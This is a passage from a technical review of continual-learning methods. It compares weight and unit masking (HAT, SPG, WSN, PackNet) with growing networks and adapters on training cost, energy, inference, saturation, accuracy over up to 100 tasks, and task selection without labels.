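| Ordinary network with replay | 13.9 | 247 MB |
| Sparse weights | 3.6 | 180 MB |
| Sparse weights and gradient mask | 3.3 | 177 MB |
| Sparse weights, gradient mask and data removal | 2.5 | 177 MB |

Sparse weights account for nearly all of the saving because they reduce the work in all three operations. The mask removed a fifth of the remaining weight gradients, which make up a third of the work, so the expected saving is about 7%. Memory barely changed because activations take up most of it, about 157 MB by the paper's formula. The formula leaves out optimizer state, where a large model would save the most memory.

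Operation counts also overstate the speedup. With 90% of the weights at zero, sparse weights and the gradient mask cut the count by a factor of about nine, to $1.5\times10^{15}$. On the processor of a Samsung Galaxy S20 phone, a batch trained only about 2.3 times as fast, even though Wang and colleagues had written software specifically for sparse matrices. Their largest reduction in operations, a factor of 23 at 95% sparsity, came with a speedup of about 3.1 times.

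### How cost grows with the number of tasks

A method that trains the same network for the same number of steps on each task has a constant cost per task. Growth loses this property if each new part takes input from all the old ones. In a progressive network, training on task $k$ requires a forward pass through $k-1$ frozen columns. If the connections between columns cost nothing, and a full training run on one column counts as one unit, task $k$ costs $1 + (k-1)/3$. For $K$ tasks the total is

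$$K + \frac{K(K-1)}{6}$$

Total work therefore grows with the square of the number of tasks. The work of retraining one network on all the data after every task also grows quadratically, but about three times as fast.

With plain lateral connections, column $j$ has $j$ weight matrices per layer, one of its own and $j-1$ lateral ones. Running all the old columns for task $k$ therefore takes $1 + 2 + \dots + (k-1)$ matrix multiplications per layer, and summing over all $K$ tasks gives a term that grows as $K^3$. The table compares the totals for equal tasks, with each method making the same number of passes over the data except where noted.

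| Method | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter per task on a frozen model | 7 | 67 |
| Gradient mask on one network | 10 | 100 |
| PackNet, with half as many extra passes for retraining | 15 | 150 |
| Progressive columns, connections at no cost | 25 | 1,750 |
| Retraining on all data after each task | 55 | 5,050 |
| Progressive columns, plain lateral connections | 95 | 58,950 |

*Training computation, in full runs of one network on one task.*

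At four columns, the most that Rusu and colleagues tested, plain lateral connections would cost about 11 runs and retraining would cost 10. Beyond that, the progressive network falls further and further behind a method that it was supposed to make unnecessary, at least on computation. (It still has the advantage of not needing the old data.)

Storing the old columns' outputs for each training example would avoid much of this computation, since frozen columns give the same outputs on every pass. The total at 100 tasks would fall to roughly 3,400 runs, plus one pass through the old columns for each task's data. This doesn't work if the inputs keep changing, as they do when training crops images at random or when a robot explores. The low-rank connections of Kushawaha and colleagues reduce the cubic term, but every frozen column still has to run to supply its features.

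The computation for some masking methods also grows quadratically with the number of tasks. SPG's importance step needs a separate forward and backward pass over the data for the output layer of every task so far, which means $t$ passes after task $t$ and $T(T+1)/2$ over $T$ tasks. If training on each task takes 50 passes over its data, the importance step adds 55 passes to 500 with ten tasks. With 100 tasks, it adds 5,050 to 5,000, about doubling the computation.

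CAT, a masking method that Ke, Liu and Huang (2021), in *Continual Learning of a Mixed Sequence of Similar and Dissimilar Tasks*, introduced, pays a quadratic cost to improve transfer. It builds on HAT, but blocks only the units that dissimilar tasks use, so training can still change and improve the units of similar ones. To find out which tasks are similar, it makes an explicit comparison with every earlier task:

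1. It trains a reference network, half the size of the main one, on the new task from scratch.
2. For each earlier task, it applies that task's mask to the frozen main network and trains a new output layer on the new task's data.
3. If that output layer classifies held-out examples better than the reference network does, CAT treats the earlier task as similar.

The longest sequence that Ke and colleagues tested has 30 tasks and needs 435 of these extra output layers, and 100 tasks would need 4,950. Konishi and colleagues could not obtain a result for CAT on 100 ImageNet tasks because its training time grew with the square of the number of tasks. SPG also has a quadratic step, but it was able to finish that sequence.

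The comparisons improved transfer. On a mix of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks and ten similar tasks of recognizing whether a celebrity was smiling, CAT scored 71.6% on the smile tasks, compared with 60.0% for HAT. Across all 30 tasks, however, it scored 68.4%, while separate networks scored 68.0%. CAT already trains a half-size separate network for every task as its reference, so a gain of 0.4 points is small for the extra work. Ke and colleagues suggest removing the explicit comparison to make the method more efficient.

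### Measured time and energy

Training with PackNet takes about 1.5 times as long as simple fine-tuning. Mallya and Lazebnik attribute this to the extra passes after pruning, not to the mask. They typically trained for 20 passes on a new task and another ten after pruning. On ordinary hardware, the estimate of 1.5 times is more realistic than the figure from Wang and colleagues, who list PackNet at $5.0\times10^{15}$ operations on CIFAR-10, against $8.3\times10^{15}$ for elastic weight consolidation. Their figure assumes that half of PackNet's weights are zero on average and that zeros require no computation.

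A timing comparison supports the view that masks save no time. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* uses a mask to keep replay from disturbing a network's current work. Training took 8.8 minutes with masked replay, 8.6 minutes with unmasked replay, and 1.0 minute without replay, so almost all of the added time came from replay. Each version ran only once, on a single processor thread.

Training only part of a network can save more energy on specialized hardware. *ENCL* (2026) trains a sub-network for each task within a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It reports 23% to 65% less training energy than replay. But it also replaces ordinary backpropagation with a rule that uses only local signals, and that rule alone reduced power by 6% to 48%, so the saving from training fewer weights is probably much smaller than the total.

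The most useful measurements for growth come from Trinci, Magistri and colleagues' *How green is continual learning, really?* (2024). They trained a pretrained image transformer on ImageNet-R (30,000 images in 200 classes), splitting the dataset first into ten tasks and then into 20. The system received no task labels at test time. Their comparison included no gradient-masking method.

| Method | Energy, 10 tasks (kWh) | Energy, 20 tasks (kWh) | Final accuracy, 20 tasks |
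|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data after each task | 2.88 | 5.53 | 82.67% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.55 | 48.98% |
| EASE, one adapter per task | 0.39 | 0.41 | 72.50% |
| MEMO, new upper layers per task, with replay | 0.56 | 1.06 | 64.58% |
| RanPAC, one adapter trained on the first task only | 0.07 | 0.05 | 77.48% |

These figures agree well with the counts above. EASE used three quarters of the energy of fine-tuning, close to the two thirds expected from skipping the weight gradients of a frozen model. With ten tasks, repeated retraining processes the equivalent of 5.5 full datasets, and it used 5.5 times the energy of fine-tuning. With 20 tasks, it processes the equivalent of 10.5 datasets, and its energy use almost doubled although the images were the same.

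MEMO also used almost twice as much energy with 20 tasks, but Trinci and colleagues attribute the quadratic growth in energy use for methods of this kind to the old images they replay. RanPAC complicates the case for growing the network, because it used less energy than EASE and was more accurate. It stopped training the network after the first task and then only collected statistics of the frozen features to build its classifier. The pretrained features were evidently good enough for most of these classes.

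The same experiments tested methods that train only prompts, which are short learned vectors inserted into a frozen model. These methods trained about a hundredth as many weights as full fine-tuning but used slightly more energy, mainly because they run the network twice, once to choose the prompts and once to make the prediction. *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* (2026) found that sharing prompts between tasks made training faster than with two earlier methods, HiDe-Prompt and NoRGa. The paper attributes the speedup to using fewer and shorter prompts in fewer layers.

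When training stops can also affect training time more than a method's overhead does. *Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (2025), a study of misinformation detectors, compared elastic weight consolidation, replay and LoRAMoE, which adds several low-rank adapters. None took more than 1.13 times as long as plain training. The study's own method added modules and an extra training stage, but on two datasets it finished sooner than plain training because it stopped early.

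Training an adapter still requires running the whole model. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) measured about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per training token (a word or piece of a word) for an adapter on a three-billion-parameter model. Training on one user's 405 records used 47% of a full battery charge. For another user's 550 records, the phone started at 85% charge and shut down shortly before training finished. Masked training of the whole model would be impractical on a phone like this, since Adam's running averages alone would take 24 GB.

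### The cost of an answer

After training, a progressive network must still run every column that feeds the one it needs. The tenth task uses ten columns, which with plain lateral connections takes 55 times as many multiplications as a single column. Low-rank connections reduce this, but the total still grows with each task. For the robot networks of Kushawaha and colleagues, the hundredth skill would use about 114 million weights, compared with 340,000 for a separate network.

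An adapter adds little computation when the task is known. One with 0.4% extra weights adds about 0.4%, or none if the system adds the product of the adapter's matrices to the frozen weights beforehand.

A weight mask adds no arithmetic either. Mallya and Lazebnik point out that software can apply it during the multiplication by switching off individual weights. But the processor must also read the mask, which is a sixteenth of the size of a model with 16-bit weights. This could slow a language model by about 6% when it generates text for a single user, because reading the weights from memory then takes most of the time.

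The zeros in a weight mask speed up inference only modestly. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the Galaxy phone, an ordinary ResNet-18 took 18.53 milliseconds per run on CIFAR-10. Removing 75% of the weights reduced this to 14.01 milliseconds, and removing 95% reduced it to 5.85. Masks on units can save more because they leave a smaller, dense matrix. If a task uses half the units in every layer, it needs only a quarter of the weights between hidden layers and can run as an ordinary, smaller network.

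### Serving several tasks at once

A busy server handles many requests together so that it reads each weight from memory once for the whole batch. Adapters allow this even if every request belongs to a different task. For a request from task $t$, a layer with an adapter computes

$$y = Wx + B_tA_tx$$

The first term uses the same matrix for all tasks, so the server can calculate it for the whole batch and then add each request's small correction. With a weight mask, the layer computes

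$$y = (M_t \odot W)\,x$$

A separate mask for each task gives each task its own full-size matrix, so requests for different tasks no longer share a multiplication. The server can group requests by task and run the whole model once for each group. It could also read $W$ once and apply a different mask for each request, but 100 requests from 100 tasks on a seven-billion-parameter model would require reading 87.5 GB of masks, compared with 5.6 GB for the corresponding adapters.

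With weight masks, a network has to run once per task when a system needs every task's answer for the same input, such as the bird species, car model and flower in one photograph. Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 from task 1 and a weight of −3 from task 2, both inputs are 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero. For task 1, the mask removes the second weight, so the output is 2. For task 2, both weights count, so the sum is −1 and the output is 0. The 2 can't be recovered from the 0, so one pass can't serve both tasks. Masks on whole filters avoid this conflict if no new filter feeds into an old one.

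Progressive columns also produce every task's output in one pass through the whole network, because the old columns take no input from the new ones. SPG takes even less compute, but it doesn't fully protect the old tasks. It has no forward masks, so one pass through the shared layers serves every output layer, and requests from different tasks can share a batch.

Adapters lose much of their advantage here, because activations differ between tasks from the first adapter onward. Without a task label, EASE passes every image through the network once per adapter, so its energy per answer grows in proportion to the number of tasks. *One Adapter, One Pass* (2026) compares several methods that keep multiple adapters with methods that continually train a single shared one, and its comparison includes the number of forward passes per image. It places the adapters in the upper nine of the transformer's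 12 blocks, so a method with many adapters could run the first three blocks once per image.

Trinci and colleagues also compared each method with retraining on all the data, and calculated how many requests it takes for the method's extra inference energy to cancel the energy it saved in training. RanPAC, which has a much larger classifier but uses only slightly more energy per answer, reached that point after more than ten million requests. EASE reached it much sooner than any other method they tested. The number depends on the size of the training set, because retraining on more data uses more energy, so a method can save more by avoiding it.

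## What happens to accuracy as tasks accumulate?

Hard masks keep old tasks at their original accuracy, but they leave fewer free weights for each new task, so the network tends to learn later tasks less well. Growing networks avoid this problem, but they score no better than masked networks in the best-known comparisons, probably because those comparisons hold total size equal, which makes every column very small. In the longest such comparison, with 100 tasks, the most accurate method was a soft mask that allowed a little forgetting.

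### How quickly a fixed network fills up

Suppose each task keeps a quarter of the weights that are still free. Task $k$ then gets $0.25 \times 0.75^{k-1}$ of the network. The last column applies this to a network of 6.5 million weights, the size used in HAT's experiments.

| Task | Share of the network it gets | Share still free afterwards | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 1,600,000 |
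| 5 | 7.9% | 24% | 510,000 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 5.6% | 120,000 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6,900 |
| 50 | 0.00002% | 0.00006% | 1 |

An even division would avoid this decline, but only if the user knows the number of tasks in advance. *SPARC*, a method from *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025), assumes this and gives every task an equal share. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate than two replay methods at 5, 10 and 20 tasks. At 20 tasks, it used 3.62 million parameters, compared with their 11.23 million. However, if the user planned for 20 tasks, no share is left for a 21st.

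By the time task 20 arrives, 99.6% of the network in the table is frozen, but the task can still use those weights, which makes the shortage of free ones less serious. How much this helps depends on how often tasks can use the same weights. In Kang and colleagues' experiment with 100 tasks of handwritten characters, WSN selected 5% of the weights for each task. Together the tasks used 11.1% of the network, compared with the 99.4% expected if WSN had chosen at random, so most of the weights a typical task used had already been selected for earlier tasks. Handwritten characters have a lot in common, however, and reuse can't supply a feature that no earlier task needed.

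### Eight tasks at equal size

Serrà and colleagues tested HAT on eight image datasets in sequence, including house numbers, traffic signs, faces and clothing. They gave every method about 7.1 million parameters and repeated the experiment ten times with the datasets in random order. Because the datasets differ in difficulty, they reported a forgetting ratio instead of plain accuracy:

$$\rho = \frac{A - A_R}{A_J - A_R} - 1$$

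Here $A$ is the method's accuracy on a task, $A_R$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $A_J$ is the accuracy of a network trained jointly on all the tasks so far. A ratio of 0 means the method matches joint training, and −1 means it does no better than guessing. If joint training reaches 80% and guessing 10%, a ratio of −0.11 means the method reaches 72.3%.

| Method | After 1 task | After 2 tasks | After 8 tasks |
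|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Progressive network | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| PathNet | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Only the output layer trained after task 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| Plain sequential training | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 |

*Average forgetting ratio over the tasks learned so far.*

PathNet, which also uses a network of fixed size, divides each layer into modules, searches for a good path through them for each task, and freezes that path.

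The name "forgetting ratio" is misleading for the progressive network, whose design rules out forgetting. Its ratio was −0.10 after the first task, when it had nothing to forget. Its whole deficit comes from learning each task less well than a joint network does. HAT's ratio started close to zero and fell slowly as the network filled, so its lead over the progressive network shrank from 0.09 to 0.05.

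Despite that trend, Serrà and colleagues doubted that the progressive network would do best on a longer sequence of tasks, because in their experiments its results got gradually worse as they planned for more tasks. With a fixed total size, more tasks mean narrower columns. In a second experiment, with ten tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the final ratios were −0.09 for HAT, −0.18 for elastic weight consolidation and −0.21 for the progressive network.

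### A hundred tasks

Konishi and colleagues ran a longer test of SPG, their soft-masking method, on sequences of 10 to 100 tasks. They used the AlexNet-style network from HAT's experiments and five random seeds. The hardest sequence split 1,000 ImageNet classes into 100 tasks of ten classes each.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.8% | – | – |
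| SPG | 58.1% | +10.2 | −1.2 |
| WSN | 51.9% | +2.9 | 0 |
| Separate networks | 49.3% | 0 | 0 |
| SupSup | 48.6% | −0.4 | 0 |
| HAT | 45.3% | −3.8 | 0 |
| Progressive network | 45.2% | −3.9 | 0 |
| PathNet | 42.0% | −7.1 | 0 |
| Plain sequential training | 30.6% | −0.7 | −17.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 25.4% | −1.2 | −22.7 |

Forward transfer here is measured against separate networks, so final accuracy splits exactly into three parts:

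$$\text{ACC} = S + \text{FWT} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

where $S$ is the average accuracy of separate networks and $T$ is the number of tasks. For SPG this gives $49.3 + 10.2 - 0.99 \times 1.2 = 58.3$, which matches the measured 58.1 apart from rounding and differences between runs.

A method can forget nothing and still score lower, because setting backward transfer to zero removes only the last term of the formula. HAT lost no accuracy on old tasks, but it learned each task 3.8 points less well than a separate network would have, so its final score was lower than that of separate networks. SPG lost 1.2 points to forgetting but learned each task 14 points better than HAT.

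An average can hide losses that matter. Someone who has certified a system on task 1 may care only about that task's accuracy. SPG also forgot more on shorter sequences, by 5.3 points with CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks and 5.9 points with it split into 20. WSN was more accurate on both, with 69.3% against SPG's 67.7% on ten tasks and 76.9% against 75.9% on 20. SPG led by a large margin only on the 100-task sequence.

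### Saturation

HAT ran out of room early on that sequence. After 50 of the 100 tasks it had completely blocked 99.8% of the weights. SPG had completely blocked 6.3% after all 100. The other sequences show that the number of tasks alone doesn't determine how fast a network fills:

| Sequence | Blocked by HAT, halfway | Blocked by HAT, end | HAT's forward transfer | Blocked by SPG, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
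| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 22.4% | 41.8% | −4.0 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 98.2% | 99.6% | −4.6 | 5.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 36.7% | 57.5% | +2.0 | 0.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | 21.1% | 38.6% | −2.8 | 3.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 tasks | 99.8% | 99.9% | −3.8 | 6.3% |

HAT used all of the network's capacity on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks but less than two fifths of it on 20 Tiny ImageNet tasks. Konishi and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately for each dataset, including the strength of HAT's penalty on new units. A strong penalty saves capacity but also limits how much each task can use, so a network with spare capacity isn't necessarily learning well.

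The overall figure also obscures what happens in the early layers, because about 97% of this network's weights are in its two large fully connected layers. On the 20 Tiny ImageNet tasks, HAT blocked only 38.6% of all weights but 95.3% of those in the first convolutional layer and 86.4% in the second. Later tasks therefore had almost no room to learn new visual features, though they had plenty to recombine existing ones. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the first layer was just as full after the ten-task version, where HAT beat separate networks by two points. The share of blocked weights is therefore at best a rough guide to how well the network can still learn.

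SPG's network is much less free than its 6.3% blocked share suggests, because that figure counts only weights with an importance of 1. A weight with an importance of 0.99 counts as free but receives only 1% of its normal gradient. If the rescaled gradients of 100 tasks followed independent bell curves, the median weight would end with an importance of about 0.99. Real gradients probably aren't that evenly spread. The slowed weights also evidently still learned, since SPG's forward transfer kept rising along the sequence.

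To check whether the softness matters, Konishi and colleagues turned SPG's importance values into hard masks. They blocked updates to every weight whose importance was above a threshold, left the others alone, and chose the best of four thresholds for each dataset. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet tasks dropped from 58.1% to 51.1%. This variant still beat HAT by almost six points, so softness can't explain all of SPG's advantage over HAT. SPG also differs from HAT in that it works on single weights instead of units and has no forward mask, so every task can use the whole network.

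Konishi and colleagues also tested the quality of the shared features by freezing the network at different points in the sequence and training a new classifier on a different dataset. After the CIFAR-100 tasks, SPG's features worked better on Tiny ImageNet than those of the other methods tested, while HAT's features got worse as it learned more tasks.

### What happens after the network is full

Wang and colleagues compared HAT with AdaHAT, a 2026 variant that loosens HAT's protection when free weights run short. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units, on 50 versions of a digit task with scrambled pixels. HAT was slightly ahead until about the eighth task, when its free weights ran out and its average accuracy fell sharply.

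The turning point comes early partly because Wang and colleagues wanted to study full networks. They set HAT's penalty on new units to 0.1, whereas HAT's own experiments usually used 0.75. Their results are more useful for understanding what happens after saturation than for predicting when it will occur.

On a 20-task version, HAT averaged 67.6% accuracy, with backward transfer of −0.1 and forward transfer of −30.5. AdaHAT, which loosens the mask after the network fills, averaged 79.9%, with backward transfer of −14.7 and forward transfer of −2.5. Compared with HAT, it lost almost 15 more points on old tasks but did 28 points better on new ones. Elastic weight consolidation, which has no mask, averaged only 52.3%.

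AdaHAT's trade-off between retaining old tasks and learning new ones depends on a setting the user must choose beforehand. When Wang and colleagues made the permitted updates ten times larger, forgetting increased and accuracy dropped. With updates ten times smaller, the method did well at first but declined after about 15 tasks. A setting that works well for 15 tasks may therefore work poorly for 50. AdaHAT's count of how many tasks use each unit also becomes less informative in a long sequence, because most units end up serving a similar number of tasks.

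The protected weights probably moved much further than the gradient multipliers imply, because Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales gradients and so partly cancels such multipliers. With the published settings, a weight that an earlier task uses gets at most about a hundred-thousandth of its gradient. Under plain gradient descent, changes that small could hardly have lowered accuracy on old tasks by 15 points.

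Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are harder to use. They measured a backward transfer of −45.6 for HAT over 20 tasks, whereas Konishi and colleagues measured exactly zero, also over 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18, which contains batch normalization, and shared normalization statistics would produce this kind of forgetting even if every protected weight were frozen. If that is the cause, the forgetting reflects incomplete protection rather than the length of the task sequence.

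### When tasks resemble each other

All the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 tasks above involve different classes. Konishi and colleagues also built sequences of similar tasks. In one, each task was to recognize whether a particular celebrity was smiling. In the other, each task was to read 62 handwritten symbols by a particular person. The ranking changed a great deal:

| Method | Average, different classes | Average, similar tasks |
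|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 66.4% | 87.3% |
| SPG | 61.8% | 87.4% |
| WSN | 60.7% | 84.9% |
| Separate networks | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| SupSup | 57.7% | 78.3% |
| Progressive network | 56.7% | 78.6% |
| HAT | 55.4% | 82.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| Plain sequential training | 42.8% | 85.3% |

Among the continual-learning methods in the table, plain sequential training rose from last to second. Learning one person's handwriting helps with the next person's and causes little forgetting of earlier tasks. Each smile task also had only 400 training images, so a separate network had very little data to learn from.

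Strict protection lowers accuracy in this setting. HAT and WSN let new tasks use old features, which is why they beat separate networks, but later data can't improve the weights that old tasks use. With SPG, backward transfer on these sequences averaged +1.8, so old tasks improved after their training ended.

Saturation also did less harm. After learning the handwriting of 20 people, HAT had blocked 97.5% of the weights but still scored 84.6%, compared with 79.7% for separate networks. Saturation is mainly a problem when the next task needs something the network hasn't already learned.

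### What equal size does to a growing network

Serrà et al. and Konishi et al. both compare a progressive network with a single masked network of about the same final size. Matching the sizes removes the main advantage of growth, which is that each new task gets as much fresh capacity as the first.

Eight columns with plain lateral connections need 36 times as many weights per layer as one column of the same width. For all eight to fit within the weight count of one network, each column has to be roughly a sixth as wide, with about 340 units instead of 2,048. The first column has to learn the first dataset by itself at this reduced width, which is consistent with its forgetting ratio of −0.10 after one task.

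With 100 columns, the factor is 5,050, so each column would be about 1/71 as wide. If every layer shrank equally, a layer of 2,048 units would shrink to 29, and the first layer's 64 filters would shrink to one. For a progressive network this narrow, tying with HAT (45.2% against 45.3%) is a surprisingly good result.

The separate networks in the same table don't follow the equal-size rule. Konishi and colleagues list them at 8.6 million parameters, the size of one network with all its output layers, but 100 full networks would have about 650 million. The separate networks' 49.3% accuracy is a better indication of what unrestricted growth can do without transfer.

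*Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (2020) let growing networks become as large as their methods required. It introduced CTrL, a set of task sequences designed to measure transfer, with five short sequences of five or six tasks and one of 100. It also introduced MNTDP, a growth method that builds a network from seven blocks. For each new task, MNTDP finds the earlier task whose features best classify the new images. It then trains seven candidate networks, each of which reuses a different number of that task's lower blocks, kept frozen, and replaces the rest with new ones. It stores only the new blocks of the best candidate.

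These are averages over the five short sequences:

| Method | Base network | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | small ResNet | 58% | 14.1 MB |
| Progressive network | small ResNet | 57% | 48.2 MB |
| MNTDP | small ResNet | 64% | 11.6 MB |
| MNTDP | AlexNet | 62% | 140.7 MB |
| HAT | AlexNet | 58% | 26.6 MB |
| HAT, widened | AlexNet | 61% | 163.9 MB |

The progressive network had full-width columns this time, and its memory use of 48.2 MB is close to the quadratic count. It did no better than separate networks, even though it used more than three times as much memory. Connections to irrelevant old columns seem to have interfered with new tasks, much as they did in Kushawaha and colleagues' robot experiments, so the progressive design has a weakness besides narrow columns. MNTDP, which selects its connections, beat separate networks while using less memory.

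The AlexNet rows give the most direct comparison between growth and masking. MNTDP scored four points higher than ordinary HAT but used five times the memory. It scored one point higher than a HAT network widened to a similar size, so size explains most of the difference on sequences this short. HAT also had an advantage because the researchers tuned its settings on the whole sequence, while MNTDP could only use the current task.

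Growth had a clearer advantage on the 100-task sequence. MNTDP beat separate networks by 18 points with less than half their memory, and it also beat a HAT network 6.5 times the usual width, the largest that fit on the graphics card. But about three quarters of those tasks had only 25 training images, and a method that can reuse whole blocks from a related task has a large advantage when data are so scarce. On ordinary ten-task sequences with plenty of data, MNTDP shared nothing between tasks, so it amounted to a set of separate networks. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) also used CTrL and found that modular methods tended to beat HAT, elastic weight consolidation and replay.

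Comparing the two methods at equal final size is right for a device whose memory can't expand. When a server has memory to spare, this comparison puts growing networks at a disadvantage for no practical reason, and accuracy per added megabyte is more informative.

### Is a larger network from the start a substitute?

An obvious remedy for a fixed network that fills up is to start with a bigger one. Serrà and colleagues tested HAT at three sizes on ten digit-recognition tasks with scrambled pixels. Its accuracy was 91.6% with 0.1 million parameters, 97.4% with 0.7 million and 98.6% with 5.8 million, so most of the gain came from the first increase in size. Elastic weight consolidation also improved, from 88.2% at the smallest size to 96.9% at the largest.

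How many extra tasks a larger network can hold depends on how many weights each task takes. If each task takes a fixed number, doubling the network doubles the number of tasks. If each takes a quarter of the free weights, a network twice as large runs equally short of weights only 2.4 tasks later, and one ten times as large does so eight tasks later. For task 100 to get as many new weights as task 20 gets now, the network would have to be about ten billion times larger. A bigger network therefore helps a method that takes only what a task needs far more than one with a fixed pruning rate. Either way, the full network uses memory and compute from the first task on, before the user knows how many tasks will come.

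Extra size might also reduce forgetting without any mask. Some earlier studies found that wider networks forget less, but one found that the benefit disappears with longer training, and another found it only in pretrained networks. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) attributes the disagreement to how much a network's internal features change during training. In "lazy" training, the features barely move from their random starting point, and the network fits the data through many tiny adjustments. In "rich" training, the features change to suit the task.

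Graldi and colleagues compared two ways of scaling up a ResNet on tasks from CIFAR-10. Under a common scheme, widening the network also makes training lazier, meaning that the features change less, and forgetting fell with width. Under a scheme that keeps feature change constant across widths, forgetting stayed about the same, so width helped only when it reduced feature change.

They then varied the amount of feature change directly, using a parameter $\gamma_0$ that runs from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Average accuracy was highest at about $\gamma_0 = 0.1$, regardless of width. Below that value, the network forgot little but learned new tasks poorly. Above it, forgetting rose steeply and widening the network brought no further benefit. When all the data was available at once, however, accuracy kept improving with both more feature change and more width.

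The best setting moved toward rich training when tasks were more alike. On Tiny ImageNet, tasks with many classes produced what Graldi and colleagues call a pretraining effect. The network learned features from the first task that also worked for later ones, so those features hardly changed afterwards. Under these conditions, wider networks forgot less and scored higher. Making a network larger is a poor substitute for protecting its old knowledge when it starts from random weights, but it becomes more useful once the network has good general features.

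None of those networks had a mask, so the results don't transfer directly to HAT or WSN. A complete hard mask prevents forgetting at any width, so extra width only adds free weights. The findings matter more for methods like SPG, which allow some change to the weights that old tasks use.

A related question is how many of a network's weights each task should train. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, analyze it in a linear model with two tasks. They compare training all the weights with freezing a shared part and training only the rest, and they find that freezing causes less forgetting when the two tasks need similar weights. For a fixed total size, their formula for the number of trainable weights that minimizes forgetting simplifies to

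$$p^* = \frac{n+1}{1-\sqrt{\eta/\xi}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples in the second task, $\xi$ is larger when the tasks need similar weights, and $\eta$ is larger when the data are noisier or the second task depends more on the frozen part. If $\eta$ is a quarter of $\xi$, the best number of trainable weights is $2(n+1)$, or about 2,000 for 1,000 examples. A model with fewer has to make large changes to fit the new data, while one with more disturbs more of what task 1 used.

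The network's total size enters this formula only through correction terms, so the best share of weights to train would be smaller in a larger network. The formula applies only if $\xi$ exceeds $\eta$, and the derivation holds the other quantities constant as the split changes, though they would vary in a real network.

Freezing most of a ResNet had only small effects. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, it reduced forgetting from 46.7 to 45.9 points and changed average accuracy from 37.8% to 37.6%. On 20 tasks of recognizing bird species, forgetting fell from 40.5 to 36.5 points, and accuracy rose from 34.4% to 34.9%. A version that He and colleagues tested, which adjusts the trainable part according to how well the gradients of successive tasks agree, did better, but it gained less than two points over full training on either sequence. Limiting how many weights change does not preserve the weights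 that each old task needs, because every new task overwrites the same trainable part, and forgetting stayed above 35 points in all these versions.

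## What if the system is not told which task it faces?

Without a task label, both strategies lose much of their advantage, because preserving a task doesn't help if the system runs the wrong part of the network. The system can guess the task from the input almost perfectly when the tasks look nothing alike. But on sequences of ten or more tasks made from ordinary photographs, accuracy drops by about 20 to 60 points, and most methods have to run every image once per task.

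### Why preserving a task is not enough

A growing network uses the task label to choose a column or adapter, although large models often use a router instead. A masked network uses the label to choose a forward mask and output layer. Masana, Tuytelaars and van de Weijer (2021) achieve zero forgetting in *Ternary Feature Masks*, on the explicit condition that the label is available at test time. In *Mitigating Interference in the Knowledge Continuum through Attention-Guided Incremental Learning*, Bhat, Renjith and colleagues (2025) still describe class-incremental learning as very hard, because the system must separate classes learned in different tasks.

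The system can run the image through every task's part of the network and take the highest output overall, but this often gives the wrong answer because training never compares one task's outputs with another's. An output layer trained only to separate cats from dogs still produces a score for each when the image shows a truck, and one of those scores may be high.

### Two factors multiplied together

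Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into two factors. If every input $x$ belongs to exactly one task, then

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{task } k)\; P(\text{task } k \mid x)$$

Task-incremental learning measures the first factor. The second is task selection. Suppose a system classifies 95% of images correctly when it has the task label, and picks the right task for 70% of images. If the two kinds of error are independent, its accuracy without the label is $0.95 \times 0.70 = 66.5\%$. (If they are not, it can be anywhere from 65% to 70%.) Perfect classification within tasks would raise the 66.5% only to 70%, while raising task selection to 80% would bring it to 76%.

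Kim and colleagues also prove that task selection is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike those in the training data. If each task has a detector that reliably rejects other tasks' images, the system can select tasks well, and the reverse also holds. The theory doesn't explain how to build such a detector, so they borrowed one. They replaced the ordinary training in HAT and SupSup with CSI, a method that uses rotated copies of images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

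| Method | Tasks | With task label | Without | Right task wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 10 | 84.0% | 41.1% | 49% |
| HAT with CSI | 10 | 92.0% | 63.3% | 69% |
| SupSup | 10 | 87.9% | 44.6% | 51% |
| SupSup with CSI | 10 | 93.0% | 65.1% | 70% |
| HAT | 20 | 85.0% | 25.6% | 30% |
| HAT with CSI | 20 | 94.3% | 54.6% | 58% |
| SupSup | 20 | 91.6% | 34.7% | 38% |
| SupSup with CSI | 20 | 95.3% | 60.2% | 63% |

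Without a task label, all these systems pick the class with the highest output across all tasks. The last column divides accuracy without the label by accuracy with it. Of the images that the right task's output layer classifies correctly, this is the share for which that layer also produces the highest output overall.

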